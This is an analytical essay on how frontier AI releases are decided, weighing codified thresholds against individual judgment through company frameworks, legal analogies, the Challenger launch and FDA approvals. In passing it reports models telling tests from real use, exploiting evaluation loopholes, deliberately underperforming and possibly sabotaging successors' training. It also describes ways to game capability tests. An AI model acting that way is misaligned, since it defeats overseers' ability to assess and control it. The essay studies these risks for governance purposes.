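# Rules and individual judgment in decisions to release frontier AI models

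## What is decided when a frontier model is released

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability yet reached. Such a model can write software, answer expert questions in biology and work through long tasks on a computer, so a company must consider what a hostile user could do with these abilities before releasing it. Companies mostly test whether a model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research. Someone must then decide how dangerous the model is, whether its safeguards are good enough and whether to release it. Rules written in advance settle some of these questions, and people use their own judgment on the rest.

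There is no agreed definition of a frontier model. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an online copy of the state's Senate Bill 53, defines one as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A developer can estimate that number before training starts, which makes the rule easy to apply, but computing power is only a rough guide to what a model can do. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of June 2, instead bases its label, "covered frontier model", on performance in classified tests of cyber capability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) sets the threshold. A very large model with modest hacking ability would therefore be covered by the California law but not by the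 federal label.

### Forms of release

The narrowest form of release is internal use, when only the company's own staff and systems run the model. Under SB 53, this does not count as deployment, which means making a model available to third parties. Large developers must still explain how they review the risks before they use a model extensively in-house. One worry about internal use is sabotage. Anthropic's safety framework, the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), treats AI systems inside AI companies as the most likely near-term source, because they could interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence people use to judge whether those successors are safe.

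A company can also give a model to selected partners first. Under the executive order, developers and officials can choose these partners together, partly to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure before the public can use the model. Public access usually means a chatbot or an API, an interface through which other companies' software sends requests to the model. In both cases, the model stays on computers that the company or its hosting providers control.

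The widest form of release is to publish the model's weights, the numbers it learns in training and uses to turn a request into an answer. Anyone can then download the model and run it on their own machines. Such models are often called "open source", but most are only "open-weight" because the developer keeps the training code and data private. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven levels of access, from models that no outsider can use to models whose weights, data and code are all free to use.

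Once a developer publishes a model's weights, it cannot take them back. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model, and went back to the previous version after outsiders found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month. Hosting sites can take down their copies, which stops casual users, but a determined person can keep a copy or get one from somebody else.

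Releasing a model's weights also weakens the protections against misuse. A company that runs its own model can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Someone who holds the weights can switch off the filters and fine-tune the model until it no longer refuses harmful requests. But open weights also let poorer institutions build on models they could not afford to train, and let independent researchers look for flaws. Both the risks and the benefits grow as models become more capable. Bengio and colleagues put the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the gap at several months. Yet *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a review of open-weight policy across several jurisdictions, found large differences in safety practice among developers and no commonly adopted standards.

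### The five steps

However a company releases a model, the decision breaks down into five steps:

1. Setting a threshold
2. Finding whether a model has crossed it
3. Judging the safeguards
4. Authorising release
5. Stopping or withdrawing the model later

A capability threshold is a written description of an ability that calls for stronger safeguards once a model has it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by the evaluation group METR, quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology, which is typical. A model crosses it if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats. "Counterfactual" means compared with what novices could have done anyway, and OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as the baseline.

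Companies test whether a model has crossed such a threshold, but the tests rarely measure the described ability directly. Testers cannot watch a novice build a weapon, for example, so they use substitutes such as exam questions, simulated tasks or trials in which people attempt harmless parts of the work with and without the model. They then have to decide what the results imply. Anthropic acknowledges that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has passed a threshold.

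Judging the safeguards means deciding whether the filters, access controls and security around the weights are strong enough for the model's capabilities. The risk that remains with these safeguards in place is the residual risk. A company may also point to marginal risk, the risk its model adds to that already posed by other available models. That comparison is reasonable for a single release, but Bengio and colleagues warn that small, individually acceptable increases can add up to a large risk.

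Authorising release is the formal decision on whether to release the model, and it is separate from the judgment that precedes it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes this separation at OpenAI, where an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the residual risk and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. The last step is to stop or withdraw a release if something goes wrong afterwards, as happened with GPT-4o. Open-weight developers mostly can't do this, so they have to get the other four steps right before anyone downloads the model, or release it in stages and learn from a small group of users first.

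### Rules, judgment and the powers to stop and waive

A codified trigger is a condition written in advance that requires a stated action when it is met. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, for example, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High threshold until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. Individual judgment is a decision that the written rules leave to an identifiable person or a small group. A single sentence in a policy often involves both. In OpenAI's rule, reaching High triggers the requirement, and people decide what "sufficiently" means. At Anthropic, the written duties of the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the company's scaling policy, include "judgment calls" on how to interpret and apply it.

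Discretion over a release can include the power to stop, which means holding back a model that the rules would allow, and the power to waive, which means releasing one that the rules would hold back. Someone with only the power to stop can cause needless delay but cannot let a dangerous model through, while someone with the power to waive can make the rules optional. A single office may hold both powers, sometimes under neither name. When OpenAI's leadership rejects a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, it is stopping a release if the group advised going ahead, and it comes close to waiving a safeguard if the group advised more protection.

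A release rule can require a lot of judgment even when it seems to leave nothing to decide. Suppose a company publishes a rule that it will not release a model that scores 70 percent or more on a test of laboratory work with dangerous viruses until the model's filters block 99 percent of harmful requests.

A new model scores 66. The head of testing knows that the team had four days, and that another week with better prompts might raise the score. She could stop there, and the rule would permit release. She continues testing, and the model scores 71. The safeguards team then writes a thousand harmful requests, and the filters block 993 of them. Then a tester finds one phrasing that gets past the filters almost every time. The rule doesn't specify whether this counts as a single failure or invalidates the whole result. The safety officer counts it as one failure, and the chief executive signs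 the release. Three weeks later, a customer posts the same phrasing online. The rule covers only release, so the chief executive has to decide whether to withdraw the model.

Nobody in this story broke the rule, but people chose the test, the threshold of 70, how long to test, which requests to use and how to count them. Changing almost any of these choices could have changed the outcome. The rule still had an effect, because with a score of 71 the company had to build and test filters that it might otherwise have skipped.

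### Who makes the rules

Most of the existing rules come from the companies. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it tests for and responds to severe risks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and by December 2025 *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted twelve. Nine of the twelve contained capability thresholds, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Companies also publish a system card with a new model, describing its tests and safeguards, and Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on the catastrophic risks of its models as a group. These practices began as voluntary, and companies can change their own frameworks. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped an earlier commitment to pause if it could not put the required safeguards in place.

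Under government testing arrangements, a developer lets officials try a model before release, and the officials may know things about weapons or cyberattacks that the company does not. The June 2026 White House order set up a voluntary version in the United States, under which the government can have access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before the developer gives it to other trusted partners. Several companies, including Google and Microsoft, had agreed the month before to give the government access to their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access*. The order expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing, so a bad test result gives officials no new power to stop a release. It leaves their other legal powers in place, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against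 Anthropic later in June.

Laws can make some of this compulsory. Under SB 53, a developer of frontier models with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a safety framework and comply with it, report on its risk assessments when it deploys a new model, and notify the state of critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The company still chooses its own thresholds and authorises its own releases. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a little more specific about what a company's rules must contain. Companies that sign it must define measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not yet reached. Companies have begun fitting their own rules to these laws, and OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to do so. Licensing would be a larger change, because a developer could not release a model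 without an official's approval.

### Comparing the arrangements

Each arrangement can be judged by the same three questions, one of which is who answers for an error. If a developer releases a dangerous model because its score fell just under a threshold, the fault might lie with whoever set the threshold, whoever ran the test or whoever approved the release. A named decision-maker makes blame easier to assign, but only if outsiders can find out what that person knew, and often they can't. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund object that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The law covers only part of this problem. SB 53 forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those that a developer made reasonably and in good faith, so a company that honestly and reasonably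 misjudges its model has not broken that provision.

Another test of an arrangement is how someone could satisfy its wording while defeating its purpose. Rules invite this when triggering them is burdensome. Williams and Freund recount that one of Anthropic's own reasons for revising its policy was that declaring a threshold crossed could bring expensive safeguards or even a pause, which gave the company an incentive not to declare it. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability may also go undetected before release. Individual judgment is vulnerable too, since a chief executive worried about a rival's launch can talk himself into reading the same evidence more generously.

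A written list of dangerous capabilities covers only those its writers foresaw. The federal threshold concerns cyber capability, so a model that was alarming only in biology would not meet it. Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for harmful manipulation, while OpenAI's tracked categories are biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. A model with a new ability to manipulate people could therefore meet a threshold at Google DeepMind but none at OpenAI. A person with the power to stop a release could act at either company, but only if someone had looked for the ability and was willing to delay a model that every written rule allowed.

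## What fixed rules and human judgment each do well

Lawyers and psychologists have long compared rules with discretion. Their conclusions about which works better depend heavily on how often the same kind of decision comes up and whether anyone later learns if it was right. Frontier model releases are rare, and the company often never finds out how wrong its decision might have been.

### Rules and standards

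A speed limit is a rule, while a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. In *Rules Versus Standards*, the legal scholar Louis Kaplow (1992) distinguishes the two by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, while a judge or official decides what a standard requires afterwards. California's threshold of 10^26 computing operations is a rule. OpenAI's requirement that risks be "sufficiently minimized" is a standard, because what counts as sufficient is decided only once the model exists.

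Rules usually cost more to write, since the writers have to settle cases that have not happened yet. Standards usually cost more to use, both for people trying to comply and for whoever judges them. It follows that a rule is worth writing when similar cases keep recurring. Suppose that a good release rule takes 180 more days of expert work to write than a standard would, and saves 20 days each time a company applies it. The rule pays for itself after nine releases. A company with four major releases a year would wait more than two years for that, and by then the rule might well need rewriting. (These figures are invented, but the structure of the calculation is Kaplow's.)

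Some parts of a release decision recur far more often than releases. A company may run the same test on dozens of unfinished versions of a model, and its filters may screen millions of requests a day. Several companies could also share one rule and split the cost of writing it. The economic case for rules is therefore decent for the routine parts of testing but weak for the final decision, which a company makes a few times a year about models that differ from one another.

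Fixed rules can handle more variety among releases than they first appear to. Kaplow distinguishes when a law gets its content from how detailed it is. A rule can be complicated, with one set of conditions for a chatbot and a stricter set for downloadable weights, and a standard can be simple. A company that finds its rule too crude can therefore add distinctions to it. But each distinction takes work and applies to fewer releases, and the writers can only include distinctions they have thought of.

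High stakes justify both putting a lot of effort into a rule in advance and having good people examine each model closely. The 20 days saved in the example above hardly matter compared with the cost of training a frontier model or the harm from a serious accident. The quality of the decision matters more, and people who decide late have an advantage there because they have seen the actual model and its test results.

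In January, nobody knows whether the summer's model will score 66 or 71, or whether a rival will launch the week before, so it is easier to agree on a sensible threshold. A chief executive interpreting a standard in June knows both, and also knows what the company would lose by delaying. That difference is probably the best reason for a company to write release rules even when it has few releases. Kaplow's other main argument for rules is that people are more likely to follow the law when they can easily find out in advance what it requires. Similarly, a safeguards team that knows in January which attacks its filters must withstand has months to build them.

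### Formulas against experts

Psychologists have tested the narrower question of whether experts or formulas make better predictions from the same information. Paul Meehl, an American psychologist, collected the early evidence in his 1954 book *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. He used "clinical" to mean any informal judgment a specialist makes in their head. The alternative, mechanical prediction, uses a fixed procedure that always gives the same answer for the same facts.

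The earliest study Meehl found used a simple formula. In *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht (2025) describes this study, which the sociologist Ernest Burgess carried out with the Illinois parole board in the 1920s. Burgess chose 21 facts about each prisoner, such as his age, the type of offence and whether he had ever held a job. He gave one point for each favourable fact and added up the points. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

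Burgess also compared his formula with two prison psychiatrists, using the records of 1,000 men. Neither psychiatrist beat the formula at predicting who would keep to his parole or who would violate it. When they expected a man to keep to his parole, the first psychiatrist was right 85 percent of the time and the second 80 percent, compared with 86 percent for the formula. When they expected a violation, the first was right 30 percent of the time and the second 51 percent, compared with 51 percent for the formula. The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", while the formula gave a prediction for every man.

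Later studies mostly came out the same way. Meehl's book counted 16 to 20 comparisons, and in all but one the statistical predictions were about as good as the experts' or better. By the 1990s there were 136 comparisons, and William Grove and Meehl wrote in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* that mechanical prediction was still "almost invariably" equal or superior. Grove and four colleagues published the full meta-analysis, a statistical pooling of those studies, in 2000. Mechanical prediction was about 10 percent more accurate on average. It was substantially better in 33 to 47 percent of the studies, depending on the analysis, while experts were substantially better in 6 to 16 percent. In 2006, Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues published a separate meta-analysis of 48 predictions, which favoured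 statistical methods in 52 percent of cases and experts in 10 percent.

Recht thinks that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Imagine sorting past cases into groups, so that within each group every recorded fact is the same. A forecaster who has only those facts cannot tell the members of a group apart, and so should give each of them the same forecast, p. Suppose that a fraction q of the group turns out badly. If the score is the squared difference between forecast and outcome (known as the Brier score), then the average error for the group is

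q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

The best forecast for a case is the rate at which similar cases turn out badly, and a table of past cases gives a good estimate of that rate as long as the future resembles the past. An expert with the same facts can match that forecast but can't improve on it. Forecasts that vary from person to person on a hunch will be less accurate on average.

The argument holds only if there are few possible outcomes, a machine can read the facts, the score is based on averages, and the future resembles the past. A release decision meets the first condition fairly well, since the main options are to release or to hold. Machines can read test scores, and language models can now process testers' written notes too.

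The other conditions are hard to meet for frontier models. Burgess knew what his 1,000 men had done after leaving prison, but nobody has comparable records for these models. A company that holds a model back never learns whether it would have caused a disaster, and a released model may seem safe only because no capable attacker has tried it yet. Averages are also less informative when a single bad release could do more harm than all the delays combined, and estimating how often such releases happen would take a very long record.

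Meehl's research gives capability thresholds only limited support, because it mostly concerns formulas with a record of outcomes behind them. Recht distinguishes mechanical rules in general from actuarial rules, which are based on how often things happened in the past. An income limit for a tax credit is mechanical, but nobody derived it from the outcomes of earlier taxpayers. A rule that holds back any model scoring 70 percent on a virology test is similar. It has the advantage of treating two models with the same score alike, but Meehl's evidence gives little reason to expect that a threshold a committee chose last year will lead to better decisions than the same committee's judgment today.

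Experts won't necessarily do well where formulas lack data. The British epidemiologist Austin Bradford Hill argued in 1952 that if every patient is unique, a doctor's experience with earlier patients is no more useful than a statistician's table. A safety officer who claims a feel for a new model is likewise relying on memories of older ones. As Recht says, neither formulas nor expert judgment work when outcomes bear no resemblance to past experience.

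Formulas also go out of date, often without anyone noticing. Recht reports that medical risk scores can stay the same for decades even though they lose their value within years. He also warns that people who routinely defer to a formula can lose the expertise needed to correct it. A company would do best to reserve formulas for smaller predictions it can check, such as how many harmful requests a filter will miss next month. For these, it can collect hundreds of outcomes and update the formula when it starts to fail.

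### The broken leg

Meehl knew that experts sometimes notice things a formula leaves out. In his best-known example, a table shows that a professor goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg should ignore the table and predict that he will stay home.

A broken leg is a good reason to override the formula because it is easy to verify, nearly settles whether the professor will go to a film, and is too rare to have affected the table. Most reasons are much worse. For example, the professor might seem tired, or have complained about last week's film. Perhaps these things matter a little, but the table already includes many Fridays when he was tired, and a forecaster who adjusts for every such clue will usually become less accurate.

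When an expert insisted that a case was different, Meehl proposed checking how often the expert had been right when he felt that way before. If the expert had done worse than the table on those occasions, his confidence was no reason to abandon it. Meehl was happy for experts to find exceptions by any method, including intuition, as long as someone counted the results.

In a release decision, a specific fact that a test missed can justify overriding its result. Discovering that the test's answers were in the model's training data could justify setting aside a frighteningly high score. A log showing that the model deliberately gave wrong answers would justify ignoring a reassuringly low one. "The team feels comfortable with this model" is a weaker reason because it doesn't identify anything the test missed. A company could ask anyone who overrides a test result to name the fact the test missed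 and say what evidence would show the override to be a mistake.

It is hard to check whether overrides improve on the rule. If a company has a few major releases a year and overrides its rule in perhaps one of them, a safety officer's whole career could provide too few cases to show whether her exceptions were better than the rule. Companies could pool their records, or track the accuracy of smaller judgments, such as whether a weakness found in testing will still be exploitable after release. Until somebody does this, claims to be good at spotting exceptions are mostly untested.

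### Goodhart's law

An AI company knows what score it wants its model to get and can do a great deal to change the result, whereas the prisoners in Burgess's study could do little about their scores. A prisoner could not change his age or the crime that had put him in prison.

The British economist Charles Goodhart described the general problem in 1975 while writing about monetary policy. Central banks had noticed stable relationships between the money supply and other parts of the economy, but these tended to break down once the banks tried to use them for control. Goodhart's law is now usually stated more broadly, as the claim that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

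A model's test score can fall without a matching fall in the danger it is meant to measure. Models that answer difficult virology questions are generally more useful to someone trying to make a weapon, so a score on such questions is a reasonable warning sign. Suppose that a score of 70 percent triggers a costly delay. A team can lower the score by removing dangerous knowledge from the model, which is the rule's purpose. It can also train the model to refuse questions that look like the test, or limit how much reasoning the model does during testing. All of these lower the score, but only the first makes the model much less dangerous. Even if nobody cheats, engineers who try several changes and keep whichever gets the model below the threshold with the least effort may end up with one that affects only the test.

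Developers can't train a model to pass test questions they have never seen, which is one advantage of the classified tests in the June 2026 executive order. But outsiders can't check whether classified tests make sense. Frequently changing the questions has a similar benefit, but makes it harder to compare one model with the next.

Human judgment gives a company a less precise target than a fixed rule does, and a reviewer who suspects that a low score is misleading can ask for another test. But a company can also learn what satisfies a reviewer. If she always asks about biology and rarely about persuasion, the company will put more work into the biology section of its safety report than into the persuasion section. And if officials judge safeguards by what seems feasible, a company has less reason to look for better ones.

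### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of its booster rockets, where rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold. NASA had a written restriction and a group of worried experts, either of which could have stopped the launch.

In July 1985, NASA placed a launch constraint on later shuttle flights because an earlier one had come back with damage to a backup O-ring seal in a booster joint. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, had the authority to waive the constraint and did so for six flights in a row. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that the senior officials responsible for Challenger's launch knew nothing about the constraint or the waivers. NASA's formal review had four levels and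 produced several inches of paper for the flight, none of which mentioned the O-ring problem.

The launch criteria also included written weather limits, and Mulloy told the Presidential Commission that he knew they covered air temperature. At a meeting the afternoon before the launch, with a very cold night forecast, he still reported no constraint from the boosters.

That evening, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, advised NASA by telephone not to launch with the seals colder than 53 degrees Fahrenheit, the lowest temperature on any previous flight. George Hardy, a senior NASA engineer, said he was "appalled" by the advice but would not launch against the contractor's recommendation, so Thiokol could still stop the launch. Its staff then left the call for about half an hour to confer privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, kept arguing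 against the launch. A senior vice president, Jerry Mason, asked the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Four managers, including Lund, made the final review, and Thiokol returned to the call and recommended launching.

Lund later explained that NASA had always made Thiokol prove that it was ready to fly. This time the managers found themselves trying to prove that the booster would fail, and they couldn't. The Online Ethics Center attributes Lund's reversal to pressure from NASA and his company's management. Stanley Reinartz, Mulloy's superior, decided not to tell the officials above him about the dispute. The commission considered it highly unlikely that those officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

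The engineers also had to rely on judgment, so the lesson is not just that NASA should have followed its rules. Boisjoly admitted that he could not quantify the danger, and someone on the call pointed out that gas had leaked past a seal on a flight at 75 degrees as well as on a colder one. A formula based on that evidence might not have stopped the launch. Boisjoly knew the leak on the colder flight was much worse because he had inspected the boosters from both, but the people above him had the power to disregard his expertise.

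The lesson that applies best to AI comes from the waivers. All six of the earlier flights landed safely, so each waiver looked reasonable afterwards, and the people at the top didn't know the restriction existed. An AI company could drift in the same way if it let a product manager waive a required test and several models then caused no trouble. Requiring a more senior person to approve each waiver and see the running total would at least make the drift visible.

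Other parts of the Challenger case transfer less well. The engineers were worried about one known component, while testers of a new model may not know what sort of failure to look for. A company can withdraw a hosted model, but NASA could not undo a launch. Publishing the weights of an open model is much more like a launch. Challenger is famous because it ended in disaster, and a presidential commission is less likely to investigate cases in which a manager overruled the engineers and turned out to be right.

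### Two drug approvals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) applies what Kaplow calls a standard, requiring "substantial evidence" that a drug works. Committees of outside experts vote on difficult cases, but their votes are only advice. Senior officials can approve a drug that the agency's own reviewers and most of the advisers would reject.

They did so in 2016 with eteplirsen, a drug for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. Its manufacturer, Sarepta, relied heavily on a study of 12 patients. In April the advisers voted 7 to 6 that the study had not shown a large enough increase in a key muscle protein to make a benefit reasonably likely. The FDA's reviewers also opposed approval, but Janet Woodcock, who ran the agency's drug centre, decided to approve the drug. One of her senior officials appealed, but the FDA commissioner let her decision stand. The FDA approved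 the drug in September on condition that Sarepta run another trial. It later approved two more Sarepta drugs for the same disease on similar evidence, so the first exception may have made the next ones easier.

The vote on aducanumab, Biogen's drug for Alzheimer's disease, was more lopsided. Biogen had stopped two large trials early because they seemed to be failing, then argued that further data from one of them showed a benefit. In November 2020 the advisers considered whether that trial could serve as the main evidence that the drug worked. Ten voted no, one was uncertain and nobody voted yes. The FDA still approved the drug in June 2021, but on the grounds that it cleared a protein called amyloid from the brain. Three advisers resigned in protest. Medicare, the public insurer for older Americans, later limited coverage mostly to patients in clinical trials. Biogen gave up the drug in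 January 2024, saying it wanted to put the money into other products.

These cases show why people want somebody to have the power to waive a rule. Families of boys with Duchenne did not have time to wait for a perfect trial, and a strict rule would have treated their situation like any other. The FDA also published its internal disagreement over eteplirsen, including the arguments of the officials who lost, so outsiders could see who had decided and why. AI companies rarely publish anything like that about a release.

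The comparison with AI is limited mainly because the risk falls on different people. A patient who takes a doubtful drug can weigh a possible benefit against a possible harm to himself. A cyberattack or an engineered virus created with a model's help would mostly harm people who had never used the model and had no say in its release. The argument for mercy towards desperate patients therefore does little to justify waiving a safeguard on a frontier model, though a similar argument might apply to a model that would speed up medical research. The dispute in both drug cases was also largely about whether the drug worked, whereas a release reviewer usually knows that a model is useful and has to decide how dangerous it is.

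### Working out what an override costs

An example with invented numbers shows how the power to stop a release differs from the power to waive a hold. Suppose companies develop 100 models, of which 10 are dangerous, and a test flags 8 of the dangerous models and 9 of the 90 safe ones. A rule that holds every flagged model and no others would release 2 dangerous models and hold 9 safe ones.

If we add a reviewer who can stop a model but cannot waive the rule, she checks the 83 models that the test did not flag. She catches 1 of the 2 dangerous ones but wrongly stops 3 safe ones, which leaves a total of 1 dangerous release and 12 wrongful holds. If she can also waive the rule, she does so for 8 flagged models, of which 6 are safe and 2 are dangerous. The totals become 3 dangerous releases and 6 wrongful holds. The last row of the table shows the result if she can waive the rule but not stop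 a model.

| Arrangement | Dangerous models released | Safe models held |
|---|---|---|
| Rule alone | 2 | 9 |
| Rule, with power to stop | 1 | 12 |
| Rule, with powers to stop and waive | 3 | 6 |
| Rule, with power to waive | 4 | 3 |

Compared with having only the power to stop, also having the power to waive leads to the release of 6 more safe models and 2 more dangerous ones. That trade is worthwhile only if a dangerous release does less harm than three wrongful holds. It clearly isn't worthwhile if a hold means a month's delay and a dangerous release could mean a serious attack on a hospital network.

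The reviewer in this example is quite good at her job. Almost half of the flagged models are dangerous (8 of 17), but only a quarter of those she waives are. She does even better when she stops models, since a quarter of those are dangerous, compared with about 2 percent of all the models that passed the test. Despite her skill, her waivers can do more harm than good, because each mistaken waiver does so much damage.

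With these numbers, letting the reviewer stop releases is worthwhile if a dangerous release is more than three times as bad as holding back a safe model, and letting her grant waivers is worthwhile if it is less than three times as bad, so there is never a reason to prefer giving her both powers. That would change if she were better at telling safe models from dangerous ones. If she granted waivers to 8 safe models and only 1 dangerous one, waivers would be worthwhile until a dangerous release was eight times as bad as holding back a safe model. Anyone who put the figure between three and eight would then want her to have both powers.

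The result also depends on how common dangerous models are. If only 1 in 100 models were dangerous, and the test and the original reviewer made errors at the same rates as before, the break-even point would rise from three holds to 33. Waiving would then look much more attractive, because nearly all the flagged models would be safe. Two people can therefore agree about a reviewer's ability but disagree about what powers she should have, because one of them thinks dangerous models are rare.

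The calculation assumes that companies behave the same way under every arrangement, which is doubtful. Once a waiver is possible, a company has a reason to try to persuade the reviewer, and her error rate may go up. The calculation also treats every dangerous release as equally harmful, though one might cause a minor fraud and another a pandemic.

The decision also depends on whose harm is counted. A company bears most of the harm from a wrongful hold, in lost sales and annoyed customers, while a dangerous release mainly hurts other people. Its chief executive could honestly judge that a dangerous release would be only twice as bad for the company as a wrongful hold, and so favour waiving the rule. Counting the harm to everyone, the release might be closer to a hundred times as bad.

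## Writing and rewriting the thresholds

In the example of the 100 models, the test flagged 17 because of where somebody had set the threshold. A lower threshold would have caught more of the dangerous models and held back more of the safe ones. Whoever writes a threshold makes much the same trade-off as a reviewer who grants waivers, but makes it in advance for all future models, and usually in words rather than numbers. When a company rewrites the threshold, it makes the trade-off again, often knowing much more about which models the change will affect.

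### What the wording leaves open

A company has to choose which dangers get a threshold. OpenAI counts a harm as severe if it would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cost the economy hundreds of billions of dollars, and tracks only abilities that could plausibly cause harm on that scale. In version 2 of its Preparedness Framework, written in April 2025, OpenAI decided that persuasion did not fit its criteria and dropped the persuasion thresholds it had set in version 1. It argued that many of the problems needed society-wide solutions. The critique *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* agreed that society would have to respond but said that this did not excuse OpenAI from tracking the ability.

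OpenAI has two levels for each danger it tracks. A model at the High level significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, while one at the Critical level creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from July 2026, has four thresholds and no such levels. The table paraphrases both companies' thresholds and italicizes the words that most need interpretation.

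| Danger | OpenAI, High | OpenAI, Critical | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Gives novices *meaningful* help with known threats | Helps an expert create a *highly dangerous* new threat, or does all the laboratory engineering itself | *Significantly* helps people with *basic* training make and use weapons; separately, replaces *scarce* experts in designing new ones |
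| Cyberattacks | Automates attacks on *reasonably* hardened targets, or the discovery and use of *relevant* flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in *many* hardened critical systems unaided, or devises and carries out *novel* attacks | No separate threshold |
| Automated AI research | Is worth a *highly performant* engineering assistant for every researcher | Is a *superhuman* researcher, or makes a *generational* advance in a fifth of the 2024 time | Replaces the whole research staff at *competitive* cost, or *dramatically* speeds up progress |
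| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate threshold | No separate threshold | Has *extensive* access and *moderate* autonomy, so that serious sabotage is *plausible* |

A model that broke into two well-protected browsers and an operating system without help would be alarming, but it might not meet OpenAI's Critical level, which refers to "many" hardened systems. Sensible engineers could take "many" to mean three or thirty. In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critic called the High level "pretty vague" and pointed out that it requires automation, although a model might make human hackers far more effective well before it could replace them.

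Anthropic defines some of its terms in footnotes. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons concerns a "well-resourced team", such as one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would replace experts of whom there are perhaps a few hundred worldwide, and the weapon could do at least as much damage as Covid-19. These details clarify which danger Anthropic has in mind but don't make testing much easier, since nobody can safely have a team build such a weapon to see whether the team still needs an expert.

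Words like "significantly" also need a baseline. OpenAI uses 2021 for biology, and Anthropic's baseline for new weapons is a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Fixed dates matter because a company that compared each model with the previous one might never see a significant increase, however dangerous its models became over several years. But as time passes, testers have to guess more about what people could have done without tools that are now common.

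Decisions require more judgment once a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI must "sufficiently" minimise the risk, and Anthropic recommends that developers make a "strong argument" that catastrophic harm has not become significantly more likely. Neither company attaches a probability to these phrases, so a safeguards team could cut the chance of a catastrophe from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 and still not know whether it had done enough.

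### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

Anthropic comes closest to a numerical rule in its threshold for automated research. It worries that AI systems could speed up AI development so much that other dangerous abilities arrive in quick succession. A model can meet the threshold in two ways.

One threshold is the ability to replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times their cost. If those employees hypothetically cost $1 billion a year, the models could cost up to $5 billion. Anthropic can estimate both costs fairly well. It's harder to know whether models could do the whole job, because the company is unlikely to take its researchers off their work to test this. A model that did 95 percent of their work would not meet the threshold, even if it had already transformed the company. Nor would a model that did all of it at six times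 the cost, although a fall in computing prices could bring it under the limit without any change in its abilities.

The other way is for AI progress to double in speed, probably because of automated research. In Anthropic's example, developers in a normal year use three times as much computing power as the year before, and their algorithms become three times as efficient. Together, these are worth a 9-fold increase in computing power, which Anthropic calls "effective scaleup". Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, so the year's effective scaleup would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold.

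This is more demanding than it may sound, because automated researchers would probably improve algorithms faster than anyone could build data centres. If computing power still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient for the combined gain to reach 81, which means three normal years of algorithmic progress in one year. Anthropic also warns that doubling researchers' productivity would not necessarily double progress.

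A doubling counts only if the new rate is twice what Anthropic would otherwise expect and twice the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly to research. "Sustained" means lasting for at least three generations of models. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly have caused much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to further acceleration.

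| Part of the test | What Anthropic can measure | What people have to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the staff | Salaries and computing costs | Whether models could do all the work |
| Doubling progress | Computing power, efficiency and test scores | How to combine these into one rate |
| The earlier baseline | Progress over past model generations | When AI's contribution became significant, and what rate to expect without it |
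| The cause | Changes in staff and computing budgets | How much of the increase came from automation |

The baseline may cause the most trouble. Once AI tools do a lot of the research, nobody can observe how fast the company would have progressed without them, and the last clean comparison gets older every year.

Anthropic has reworded this threshold twice since February 2026. The February version referred to compressing two years of progress from 2018–2024 into one. Anthropic (2026) explained in its online policy log that readers could take this to mean doubling either progress itself or researchers' productivity. In April it specified that it meant progress.

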